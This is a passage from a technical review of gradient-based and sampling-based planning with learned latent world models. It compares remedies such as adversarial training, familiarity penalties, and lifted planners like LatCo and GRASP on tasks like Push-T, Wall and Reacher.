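The method borrows from DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert supplies the correct action for states the learner reached itself. Here the simulator supplies the correct next state. If the planner relies on a false prediction, the new data contain the same actions with their real outcome.

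This method requires access to a simulator, which is fairly slow. Simulating 25 moves took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds depending on the task, compared with 0.03 seconds for the world model. For Push-T, Agrawal and colleagues used 6,000 planner-made trajectories, which would take about 1.6 hours to simulate one after another. A real robot would have to attempt each of these plans, and some might be bad.

### Adversarial World Modeling

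The second remedy needs no simulator. It looks for small changes to recorded latent states and actions that make the prediction as bad as possible, and trains the model to predict well in spite of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_z|\le\epsilon_z,\;|\delta_a|\le\epsilon_a} \big\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\, a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2\right].$$

The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ apply to every coordinate separately. Solving the inner maximization exactly would be expensive, so the algorithm takes a single step:

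```
for each batch of recorded steps (z, a, z′):
    δ ← random numbers between −ε and ε, one per coordinate of z and a
    g ← gradient of the prediction error with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + 1.25 ε · sign(g), clipped to between −ε and ε
    train the model to predict z′ from z + δ_z and a + δ_a
```

This is the fast gradient sign method from research on adversarial images. Taking several smaller steps finds stronger perturbations, but Agrawal and colleagues got comparable planning results from the single step with much less computation.

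The training target $z'$ is slightly wrong after the perturbation because it stays the same. If the true dynamics are $z' = z + a$, increasing the action by 0.02 should move the next state by 0.02, but training teaches the model to ignore the change. The error is minor with the limits used on Push-T, which are 0.02 for actions and 0.05 for visual latents. Much wider limits could make the model respond too little to real differences between actions, although Agrawal and colleagues found planning robust up to a radius of one standard deviation for actions and half a standard deviation for latents.

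### Results of the two remedies

The table gives success rates with replanning. The gradient planner uses Adam, and CEM plans with the unmodified model.

| Task | Gradients, unmodified model | Gradients, Online World Modeling | Gradients, Adversarial World Modeling | CEM, unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

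With adversarial training, gradient descent matched CEM on Push-T and outperformed it on the two navigation tasks, in roughly a tenth of CEM's planning time. These results changed slightly in the revised paper. The first version reported 94% for adversarial training on both PointMaze and Wall, and 90% for CEM on PointMaze. All the rates in that version are multiples of 2%, as expected from 50 trials, so a four-point difference would be two episodes.

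In this comparison, CEM plans with the unmodified model and the gradient planner uses the retrained one. In the first version, CEM with the adversarially trained model reached 92% on Push-T, 98% on PointMaze and 94% on Wall, matching or beating gradient descent on each task. The gradient planner's lead over CEM therefore came from the retrained model, while using gradients made planning faster.

Replanning also hides much of the difference between the models. These are the first version's results for a single plan executed to the end:

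| Planner and model | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, unmodified | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Gradients, Online World Modeling | 52% | 14% | 18% |
| Gradients, Adversarial World Modeling | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| CEM, unmodified | 78% | 90% | 74% |

Adversarial training improved single plans on all three tasks, while Online World Modeling made them slightly worse on two. Online World Modeling's 20-point gain on PointMaze appeared only with replanning. CEM's 74% on Wall comes from the original DINO-WM paper, but Agrawal and colleagues got 32% when they tried to reproduce it.

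Tasks with deformable or loose material are scored by the Chamfer distance between the final and goal shapes, where lower is better. For a robot arm pushing a rope, adversarial training cut the gradient planner's distance from 1.73 to 0.93, which equals CEM's distance with the unmodified model. For a pile of small particles, the gradient planner's distance fell from 0.30 to 0.24, but CEM's rose from 0.22 to 0.28, so adversarial training doesn't help every planner on every task. With IRIS, a world model that learns its own encoder, the success rate on Wall rose from 0% to 8% for gradient planning and from 4% to 6% for CEM, but all four rates are too low to support a conclusion about the method.

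### Does more data close the gap?

Agrawal and colleagues infer that wider data coverage alone doesn't close the gap. Online World Modeling is a good test of this because it adds the kind of trajectories that the planner produces to the training data. On Push-T, the one-step error on planned sequences fell below the error on expert sequences, as intended, but the success rate stayed at 76% with replanning and at about half without it. Something other than unfamiliar states must have caused most of the remaining failures on Push-T.

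A likely cause is the shape of the cost surface. Correct predictions along the planner's trajectories don't guarantee useful slopes between those trajectories. Adversarial training instead penalizes sharp changes around every recorded step. In the plotted slice for Push-T, the low-cost region around the expert's actions was smoother and broader after adversarial training.

In PointMaze, by contrast, planner-made data raised success from 68% to 88%. For goals 50 moves away, it raised success from 70% to 96%, compared with 88% for adversarial training. In this task a force pushes the ball and there is no block to touch, so perhaps the main problem was missing coverage. On Push-T with goals 50 moves away, planner-made data again made no difference (success stayed at 16%), while adversarial training reached 26%.

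The amounts of data were also unequal. For Push-T, Online World Modeling used 6,000 new trajectories, while adversarial training perturbed the full set of about 20,000. Each retraining also changes the model, so the next search may find errors that the earlier trajectories don't cover. The experiment shows that this much planner-made data was not enough on two of the three tasks, but it doesn't rule out that several times as much would be enough.

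Some older evidence supports the narrower claim that a large volume of training data isn't enough. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They then ran 10,000 Adam steps to find valve settings for the next 30 hours that would raise the production rate quickly. The plan switched the valves abruptly, the reactor departed far from the network's forecast, and the pressure exceeded its limit. One set of hand-designed controllers had produced all the training data, so the data covered little of what the optimizer could try.

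### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

Boney and colleagues described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model and suspected that this was why few people used gradients for planning. A better optimizer is more likely to find the model's errors. To address this, they changed the planning objective rather than the world model, so that a plan had to resemble the training data as well as have a high predicted reward.

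They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder $g$, on short windows $x$ of recorded states and actions. Its task is to remove Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ from a window. For the best possible denoiser,

$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the density of the noisy data. The correction points toward more common windows and is large where the density falls off steeply. The planner minimizes

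$$J + \alpha \sum_t \lVert g(x_t) - x_t \rVert^2,$$

so it pays for each window that the denoiser would change a lot. For the reactor, the penalized plan reached all its targets in about ten hours, faster than the hand-designed controllers, and the forecast stayed close to the real process.

The cheetah results show how much more gradient descent depended on the penalty than CEM did. Boney and colleagues used world models trained on 300 episodes of running and averaged the return over three models with five episodes each:

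| Planner | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 |

Adam's actions drove the simulator into unstable states without the penalty, but Adam did about as well as CEM once the penalty was added. CEM's 18% gain is uncertain because the standard deviations are around 3,000. On a cart and pole, which has only one action dimension, neither planner exploited model errors and the penalty made no noticeable difference. This agrees with the 50-number example, although the cheetah is also harder to model.

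A familiarity penalty can have errors of its own. Boney and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could exploit an ordinary density model just as it exploits the world model, but they argue that a denoiser avoids this by learning the gradient of the log density directly. Their argument is incomplete because the penalty is zero wherever that gradient is zero, including at the point of lowest density between two clusters of data. If half the recordings pass a block on the left and half on the right, a plan that runs straight into the block could count as familiar. The penalty also discourages exploration. In experiments where the agent gathered its own data, it learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten.

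*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) applied the idea to DINO-WM. Jing and Boularias trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the latent states in the training data. A predicted state that it reconstructs badly is probably unlike the training data, so they added the reconstruction error at every step to the objective that CEM minimizes. They trained the world model on little data, for instance 100 trajectories of 20 frames for the particle task, so that its gaps would affect planning. Adding the reconstruction error reduced the Chamfer distance from 1.39 to 1.01 for rope, from 9.2 to 5.4 for cloth and from 0.39 to 0.36 for particles.

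Each average covers five scenes, and the best penalty weight differed between tasks. For particles, a weight of 0.125 gave a worse result than no penalty, while 0.25 gave the best result. Heavy weights generally reduced the gain, probably because staying in familiar states then counted more than reaching the goal. The rope and cloth results are encouraging, but the choice of weight probably makes them look better than they are.

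*LePlanner* (2026) penalizes unusual actions instead. It trains a network that proposes a plan and refines it through a frozen LeWorldModel. A separate density model, fitted to recorded actions in their latent context, scores how unusual each planned block of actions is. The penalty applies only to scores above the 95th percentile for real actions, so ordinary variation is not penalized. Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC penalizes the model's uncertainty for a similar purpose.

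### Sampling planners also find adversarial plans

Sampling may protect a planner from only some model errors. CEM's tiny gap on PointMaze and its smaller need for a penalty have encouraged the view that sampling offers this protection, but the 50-number example suggests a limit. In that example, CEM would keep the candidates for which $x + \frac{1}{7}\sum y_i$ is close to 1. If it samples from a standard Gaussian and keeps only very good candidates, their average is $x = 0.5$ and $y_i \approx 0.07$, the same plan that gradient descent found. Averaging over samples removes errors that vary rapidly from one plan to the next, but not an error that points the same way everywhere.

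Tian and colleagues tested a sampler, CEM, by running it once on each problem, executing its current plan in the simulator after every round, and comparing the outcome with the prediction. On DINO-WM's Wall task, with 148 problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tripling the candidates per round to 900 gave 45% success after 30 rounds, not significantly better than 39%.

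This may partly explain why Agrawal and colleagues could not reproduce the published CEM result on Wall. They used 30 rounds, while the released settings for that task stop after 10. But even CEM's best round in the new tests stayed well below the published 74%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

To compare planners, Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the fraction of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan solves after at least one round. They compute it for three models, including JEPA-WM, which Terver and colleagues released.

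| Model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 47% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 8% | not tested |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

Agrawal and colleagues measured CEM's gap on PointMaze, one of the two tasks where CEM lost nothing. Their result is sound for that task but provides little evidence about Wall or Reacher.

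The adversarial rate somewhat overstates the damage from a long search, because a borderline problem may flip between solved and unsolved from round to round, and one lucky round is enough to count it as solved. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, but about a third of those were unsolved even at its best round, when it solved about 83. On Cube, where the adversarial rate is 16%, success fell only from 68% at its peak to 64%. The drop in success on Wall, from 56% to 39%, is cleaner evidence of the damage. Ranking error is clearly involved, because the failing plan had a lower cost under the model than the successful one in all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the two.

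Most of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the data. In the released recordings, the agent moves two units in the images for each unit of action but only one unit in the stored positions, which the model also learns to predict. The adversarial plans used oversized actions that exploited this inconsistency. After the model was fine-tuned on positions corrected with the simulator, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels barely helped. Agrawal and colleagues used the same recordings, so some of their improvement on Wall may have come from making the model less sensitive to this error.

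Limiting the actions to the recorded range raised success on Wall only to 52% and lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, just 3% of the planned actions lay outside the range, and the adversarial plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Pham and Bera show a Push-T search in which CEM lowered the latent cost to 4.40, below the expert's 4.75, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's and the plan as a whole moved away from the expert's controls. A plan can differ from the expert's and still succeed, so this single trace doesn't prove that the plan failed.

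### Checking a plan against its own forecast

These results also weaken the case for penalties based only on predicted states. Tian and colleagues tested several measures of familiarity on plans for problems that CEM had already solved. The best measure scored 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube at separating failing from successful plans, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The planner had chosen those plans because their predicted final states looked like the goal, so the familiarity of those states is no evidence that the actions will produce them.

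Their own penalty compares the forecast with the actions. A small network looks at two consecutive latent states and estimates what the agent did between them. If the plan's actions don't match this estimate, the model's prediction is inconsistent with how such states are connected in the recordings. An earlier method called ACID compares individual actions, but the models in these tests predict one state for every five actions, and many combinations of five lead to the same state. On TwoRoom, a network could recover the sum of the five almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.96) and the individual actions not at all (−0.04). The penalty therefore uses only the sum $s(a_t)$:

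$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_t \big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_t$ are predicted states and $g$ is the small network. The planner adds $r$ to its cost after rescaling it to a comparable spread.

With this check, CEM's final plan on Wall succeeded in 76% of problems. The check used no corrected labels and added at most about 3% to planning time. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%, and MPPI's success with JEPA-WM on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors, a common alternative in reinforcement learning, resulted in 61% success on Wall. Planners that had few adversarial plans did not improve significantly, and some got worse. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, CEM's success fell from 67% to 52%.

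Replanning made the check less important on Wall, where CEM reached 88% success without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. All these tests used sampling-based planners. A gradient planner would also differentiate through the checking network, and could exploit errors in both networks at once.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that replanning can hide bad action choices even where CEM does well. They executed the candidate action sequences that planners had considered for DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. Choosing by the model's score gave better actions than chance, but often missed a successful sequence that the search had already found. On PointMaze, 91% of episodes succeeded, yet the top-scored candidate at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. The search had presumably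 reached a region with many workable plans, where the remaining differences in score meant little. Replanning then corrected some of the bad choices.

### Replacing CEM's first elite set

CEM uses the best-scoring candidates from each round, called the elite set, to decide where to sample next. Wrong scores can therefore misdirect the search as well as the final choice of plan. If the model ranks the wrong candidates first, CEM may never sample a good plan that the model would have scored well.

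Cai and colleagues isolated this effect with simulated walkers and cheetahs. They trained six Dreamer models for each task, fitted a simpler prediction model on top of each, and planned from four saved states per model. CEM ran for four rounds with 256 candidates and 32 elites, over a horizon of 15 steps. After the first round, they split each search in two. One branch continued from the 32 candidates that the model ranked best. For the other, they executed all 256 candidates in the simulator and kept the 32 with the lowest real cost. After that, both branches used matched random numbers and the same model for every ranking, including the choice of the final plan.

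The branch with the corrected elite set ended with a lower real cost in all 12 combinations of task and training seed. The average reduction was 0.33 for the walker and 0.77 for the cheetah, as a fraction of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real cost among the first 256 candidates. Six of the 12 combinations used seeds that Cai and colleagues had held out when choosing the prediction model. In several of those six, the corrected branch was worse after one more round but better by the end.

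Three further rounds with the same flawed model didn't remove the difference. A second measurement suggests why. Cai and colleagues counted how often their prediction models put two candidates in the same order as the simulator did. In the last round, the average over four kinds of model was 50.3% for the walker and 52.3% for the cheetah, while random guessing would give 50%. With rankings this poor, the final choice is not much better than a random draw from the last set of candidates, so moving the whole set to a better region improves the result even though the model is no better at choosing.

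Sampling doesn't protect CEM from ranking error, and an early error can do lasting damage. But the experiment doesn't show CEM favoring plans whose cost the model underestimates, as happened on Wall. A ranking close to chance can also make the search ineffective, without favoring any particular kind of bad plan. The prediction models were weak, and the costs measured how closely the body followed a target motion, so the size of the effect may be different with stronger world models.

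Correcting the elite set in this way requires executing 256 plans before choosing one, which no agent can do outside a simulator. Cai and colleagues conclude that only search error can be reduced without access to the environment, and their gradient steps target only that error. They test these steps on 52 trained models. Their conclusion must hold for gradients of the same planning cost, but the check on summed actions shows that recorded data can still reduce ranking error if a second network extracts information from the data that the planning cost omits.

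## Does optimizing intermediate states help?

Part of a planner's search error comes from the rollout. The first action affects the cost only through every later application of the model, so its gradient contains a long product of Jacobians. The predictions must also run one after another. A planner can avoid both problems by treating the intermediate latent states as variables too. It starts from a guess at the whole trajectory and changes states and actions together until each state follows from the one before.

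Optimizing intermediate states is an idea from optimal control. Collocation treats the state at every step as an optimization variable, while multiple shooting splits the trajectory into short rollouts and constrains each one to end where the next begins. Psenka and colleagues call states optimized this way "virtual states" and describe planners that use them as "lifted."

### Virtual states and gaps

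A lifted planner holds the start and the goal fixed and solves

$$\min_{\substack{a_1,\dots,a_H\\ z_2,\dots,z_H}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad z_1 = E(o_1), \quad z_{H+1} = z_g.$$

Each term is the squared gap between the model's prediction from one state and the next state in the guess. If every gap is zero, the trajectory is an ordinary rollout that ends at the goal.

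The planner already has a value for every $z_t$, so it can compute all $H$ predictions in one batch. A gradient step takes about as much arithmetic as before, but the forward and backward passes are only one model call deep. Each DINO-WM call covers five moves, so a 50-move plan would otherwise need a chain of ten calls.

Each virtual state appears in only two gaps, so its gradient contains no long product. For linear dynamics, Psenka and colleagues prove that the largest curvature $L$ satisfies

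$$L \;\le\; 6\,\big(1 + \lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\big),$$

which doesn't depend on the horizon. The two modes $z' = 1.2z + a$ and $y' = 0.5y + b$ show how much this matters. Over 50 steps, their rollout costs had curvatures of $3.8\times10^8$ and 2.7, so no single step size suited both. In lifted form, every nonzero curvature of either mode lies between 2 and 12. A step size of 0.1 works for both and shrinks the combined size of the gaps by at least 20% per step.

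Lifting makes the plan easier to find but doesn't make it less sensitive to early errors. When the agent executes the actions, nothing returns it to the virtual states, so an early gap grows just as an early error does in a rollout. The optimizer therefore has to make the gaps tiny, or the agent has to replan.

Walls are a harder problem. Suppose a wall 0.1 thick stands between the ball at (0, 0) and its goal at (2, 0). One virtual state can be on the near side of the wall and the next on the far side. All other moves are exact, so the total penalty is only 0.01, although the real ball stops at the wall, 1 unit from the goal. Sliding the states slightly up or down the wall doesn't shrink the gap, even with a larger penalty. Psenka and colleagues show a plan stuck in a similar way, with a gap in the middle that no small change to the states or actions can reduce.

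### LatCo

Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, brought collocation to models learned from images. Their planner, LatCo, maximizes predicted reward subject to the learned dynamics. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$\sum_t \Big[-r(z_t) + \lambda_t\big(\lVert z_{t+1} - f(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2 - \epsilon\big)\Big]$$

over states and actions, where $r$ is the predicted reward and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. It adjusts each weight $\lambda_t$ as it goes. If a squared gap is 100 times the tolerance, its weight grows by 46% per update, and once the squared gap falls below the tolerance, the weight shrinks.

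The weights start low, so the early plans can break the laws of physics. In a task where a robot has to push a thermos with a stick, the first plans show the stick flying through the air by itself. LatCo finds a rewarding outcome this way within about ten steps, then uses the remaining steps to find a way to reach it. A planner that searches only over actions has to find both at the same time.

The tests used simulated robot tasks with a reward only for completing the whole task:

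| Task | LatCo | CEM | MPPI | Gradient descent on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 91% | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| Pressing a button | 55% | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Closing a window | 49% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Closing a drawer | 46% | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| Pushing | 38% | 22% | 21% | 19% |
| Thermos and stick | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer | 13% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

Each agent kept training its model on data that its own planner collected, so a better planner also collected better training data. The table probably overstates how much the planners themselves differ. On the button task, success fell from 55% to 38% when Rybkin and colleagues enforced the dynamics from the start, which supports their explanation of why LatCo works.

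LatCo's advantage mostly disappeared when tasks gave rewards at every step. Gradient descent on actions had a higher return than LatCo on an arm-reaching task (756 against 559), as did CEM on a running cheetah task (326 against 245), although LatCo led on a four-legged walker task. A JEPA planner's distance to the goal also gives a signal everywhere, though sometimes a misleading one, so LatCo's large gains may not carry over to JEPA planners.

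LatCo's speed depends on a specialized optimizer, Levenberg-Marquardt, which uses the Jacobians of the gaps to estimate curvature. Each gap involves only neighboring states, so the computation per optimizer step grows linearly with the horizon. Levenberg-Marquardt converged 10 to 100 times faster than gradient descent.

Optimizing states directly is also convenient when a planner has an idea of what the trajectory should look like but not of which actions would produce it. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) applies latent collocation to this problem, optimizing states and actions together under a learned model's dynamics.

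### Adversarial latent states

Free states give the optimizer many more variables to exploit. A 50-move Push-T plan has 100 action variables, and with DINO-WM its nine virtual states add about 680,000 state variables. The planner can change each of these directly, including in ways that no action could produce.

Suppose the model's prediction is 10 units from the goal, and the state Jacobian multiplies changes in one direction by 100. Shifting the virtual state by 0.1 in that direction makes the model predict the goal, even though the real block hasn't moved. The squared distance between the virtual state and the previous prediction rises from 0 to 0.01, while the squared distance between the model's new prediction and the goal falls from 100 to 0. Spread evenly over the 75,000 numbers in a DINO-WM state, the shift changes each by about 0.0004.

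Psenka and colleagues nudged states until the model predicted the goal in one step, which shows that such directions exist. They attribute this to encoded images occupying a thin surface within the latent space. Training determines how the model responds to movement along this surface but barely constrains its response to movement off it. A rollout planner is less exposed to this problem because it can reach only states that some action sequence produces in the model.

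One remedy is to change the model. Agrawal and colleagues' adversarial training targets this weakness directly because it perturbs latent states as well as actions, but they tested it with ordinary rollouts. Another remedy is to keep the model and ignore its gradients with respect to states.

### No exact loss without state gradients

Psenka and colleagues prove that no loss can ignore state gradients and still enforce the dynamics exactly. Two steps are enough for the proof. The start $z_1$ and the goal $z_3 = z_g$ are fixed, and the planner chooses $z_2$, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The loss can be any smooth function $\Phi$ of these choices and of the predictions $p_1 = f(z_1,a_1)$ and $p_2 = f(z_2,a_2)$. It would have to meet two conditions for every smooth model:

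- Its minimizers are exactly the trajectories without gaps.
- Its gradient with respect to $z_2$ doesn't depend on the state Jacobian $A_2$.

By the chain rule, that gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial z_2} + A_2^\top \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial p_2}.$$

Two models can make identical predictions at the current point and have completely different Jacobians there. The gradient is the same for both only if $\partial\Phi/\partial p_2$ is zero. Since this holds at every point, the loss doesn't depend on the second prediction.

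Two models can agree about the first step but disagree about which intermediate state leads to the goal. The loss function is the same for both, so its minimizers are too. But their trajectories without gaps differ, which contradicts the first condition.

The theorem concerns gradients of a single loss. Stopping the gradient, which means treating a quantity as constant when differentiating, produces updates that are generally not the gradient of any loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these updates, but they have a closely related problem.

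### GRASP step by step

Psenka and colleagues built GRASP (Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner) around stopped state gradients. It starts with all actions at zero and the virtual states scattered around a straight line from start to goal.

```
repeat until the plan succeeds or time runs out:
    100 times:
        p_t ← f(z_t, a_t) for all t at once, with no gradient into z_t
        L ← Σ ‖p_t − z_{t+1}‖² + γ Σ ‖p_t − z_g‖²
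        a ← a − η_a · ∂L/∂a
        z ← z − η_z · ∂L/∂z + σ · Gaussian noise
    25 times:
        take an ordinary gradient step on the cost of the full rollout
    reset the virtual states to the rollout
```

**Stopped state gradients.** With the gradient into the model's state input stopped, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t+1}} = 2\,(z_{t+1} - p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t} = 2B_t^\top\big[(p_t - z_{t+1}) + \gamma\,(p_t - z_g)\big].$$

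The updates move each virtual state toward the prediction before it, and adjust each action to bring its prediction closer to the next virtual state and the goal. Because they contain no state Jacobian, the optimizer can no longer shift a state just to make the next prediction look better.

**A goal term at every step.** Stopping the gradient also keeps information about the goal from traveling backward in time. Without the term weighted by $\gamma$, the last action would be optimized to reach the goal, while the earlier ones would only be optimized to match states that in turn follow the predictions. The term gives every action its own gradient toward the goal.

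That pull favors immediate progress toward the goal. For linear dynamics, Psenka and colleagues prove that the updates without noise converge at a rate that doesn't depend on the horizon, provided every action direction has a distinct effect on the state. But the updates converge to a greedy plan, in which each action brings the state as close to the goal as it can in one step. For two steps of $z' = 1.2z + a$ with the goal at 1, this plan is (1, −0.2), which is harmless. But if a wall stood between a ball and its goal, a greedy plan would push the ball into the wall and keep it there.

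**Noise on the states.** The noise is meant to get the search away from such plans. If a prediction stays fixed, the virtual state after it settles into a Gaussian cloud around it with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4\eta_z(1-\eta_z)}$$

in every coordinate. At a step size of 0.1, the spread is about $1.7\sigma$, however long the plan. The same noise added at each step of a 50-step rollout of $z' = 1.2z + a$ would grow to about $14{,}000\sigma$. GRASP can therefore explore around every step without losing the rest of the trajectory. A displaced state also gives the next action a different starting point, possibly one from which the goal is easier to reach.

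The virtual trajectory usually still has gaps, so GRASP periodically switches to ordinary gradient descent on the actions. This phase backpropagates through the whole rollout and uses the state Jacobians that the rest of the method avoids.

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues argue in *GRASP* (a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML) that action gradients can be trusted because a single action has few coordinates and the recordings cover them densely. This is plausible for one action taken from a familiar state. It's less convincing for a noisy virtual state that no image would produce, and it doesn't cover sequences of ordinary actions that lead the model to wrong predictions only in combination.

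### Success inside the model

The main experiment uses DINO-WM on Push-T, with 500 trials per setting. Each cell gives the success rate and the median time of the successful trials:

| Moves | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 15.0%, 598 s | 59.0%, 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 4.2%, 1,115 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 2.0%, 232 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
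| 70 | 7.8%, 156 s | 12.0%, 103 s | 0% | 16.0%, 80 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 6.4%, 161 s | 0% | 10.4%, 59 s |

GRASP solved more problems than gradient descent at every horizon and more than CEM from 50 moves on. CEM's small lead at 40 moves is within the noise. The times are harder to compare because they cover only solved problems, so a planner that solves only easy ones can look fast. Even so, GRASP's median time was lower than either of the others' in every row, while it solved about as many problems or more.

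LatCo's results show that free states alone don't help here. The adapted version optimizes the gaps directly in DINO-WM's latent space, without the reinforcement-learning setting LatCo was built for. It did much worse than ordinary gradient descent, as one would expect if the optimizer exploits adversarial states.

GRASP helps little with short plans. On Push-T plans of 10 to 30 moves, it succeeded in 100%, 89% and 75% of trials, compared with 100%, 96% and 76% for CEM. On the Wall task it failed in 5% to 8% of trials, about as often as gradient descent and more often than CEM, so adding noise to the states evidently doesn't reliably produce a plan that gets around a wall.

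The ablations, on Push-T at 40 moves, separate the ingredients:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| GRASP | 59.0% |
| No full-rollout steps | 1.6% |
| 10 full-rollout steps at a time | 48.0% |
| 50 full-rollout steps at a time | 58.0% |
| No noise | 54.8% |
| Twice the noise | 50.6% |
| State gradients not stopped | 46.6% |

Without full-rollout descent, the method almost never works. The lifted phase seems to mainly provide good starting points for an ordinary gradient planner, which then makes the plan consistent with the model. GRASP falls below plain gradient descent (51.0%) if the state gradients aren't stopped. The four-point gain from adding noise could be chance.

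Psenka and colleagues also tested noise without lifting, using gradient descent through an ordinary rollout. When they scored all predicted states and added noise to both states and actions, the success rate was 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, about ±4.4 points, includes GRASP's 59.0%. At this horizon, lifting clearly saves time, but its effect on the success rate is uncertain. There is no such comparison at the longer horizons, where GRASP's lead over plain gradient descent is relatively larger.

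All these success rates count plans that reach the goal in the learned model, so they compare how well the planners search but don't show that the plans work outside it. Even an adversarial plan like the ones Tian and colleagues found would count as a success. The problem probably gets worse at longer horizons, where predictions are less accurate and GRASP has its advantage.

The ICML poster repeats the Push-T figures and adds tests with other models:

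| Task and model | Moves | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP or variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, LeWorldModel | 75 | 38% | 42% | 70% |
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 75 | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 50 | 58% | 56% | 66% |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 75 | 64% | 50% | 68% |
| Reaching, JEPA-WM | 30 | 12% | 6% | 19% |

Only the Reacher result comes from the standard method. On Push-T, Psenka and colleagues replaced the full-rollout gradient steps with CEM, so that gain comes from a hybrid method. In the other three rows, the planner keeps the gradient steps but gradually changes the noise and the goal weight during the search. It is unclear from the poster whether success means reaching the goal in the simulator or in the model.

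### Success in the simulator

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, ran lifted planners with LeWorldModel and executed the plans in the simulator. Each plan covered 50 moves without replanning, with 100 episodes and three planner seeds per task. They counted episodes in which the agent reached the goal at any time, and those in which it was at the goal at the end:

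| Task | LatCo, any time / end | GRASP, any time / end | CEM, any time / end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 29% / 21% | 31% / 22% | 35% / 29% |
| Push-T | 0.7% / 0.3% | 9% / 0.3% | 35% / 28% |
| TwoRoom | 3% / 2% | 9% / 5% | 50% / 50% |
| Reacher | 36% / 19% | 81% / 11% | 77% / 64% |

CEM had the most successes at the end of the episode on all four tasks. On Push-T, GRASP left the block at the goal in about one in 300 episodes, far below its 43.4% inside DINO-WM at the same horizon and the 46% that the poster reports for the variant.

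Several differences could contribute. The DINO-WM figure comes from another model, and the poster's figure comes from a variant with CEM steps. Feng and colleagues also adapted GRASP themselves, and its results depend heavily on its settings. They didn't test plain gradient descent, so the problem may not be specific to the virtual states. Still, this is direct evidence that GRASP's advantage inside a model doesn't reliably carry over outside it.

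On Reacher, the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. With GRASP, the arm usually passed through the goal and then moved away. The goal term at every step favors early arrival, and errors in the later predictions may then have carried the arm past the goal. An agent that replans on arrival might be able to stop there, so the 81% and 11% success rates measure quite different abilities.

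Predictions did get worse over long plans. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the mean squared error was 0.031 over the first five prediction steps and 0.185 over the first 15. Feng and colleagues therefore changed the model instead of the planner. The new model takes the current state and a sequence of actions and predicts all the resulting states in one pass, without feeding any predicted state back in. It had lower errors than LeWorldModel on all four tasks and made CEM planning 3.3 times faster on average. Such a model offers much of the parallelism of a lifted planner without having the optimizer adjust the states as separate variables.

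On Reacher, the new model raised success at the end from 64% to 97% for CEM and from 19% to 79% for LatCo, but lowered it from 11% to 0.7% for GRASP. A related model also predicts several steps directly, but LatCo and GRASP had to use it one step at a time, and their virtual trajectories ended up far from its actual rollouts. The optimizer had improved a chain of one-step predictions that didn't match the model's long-range forecast.

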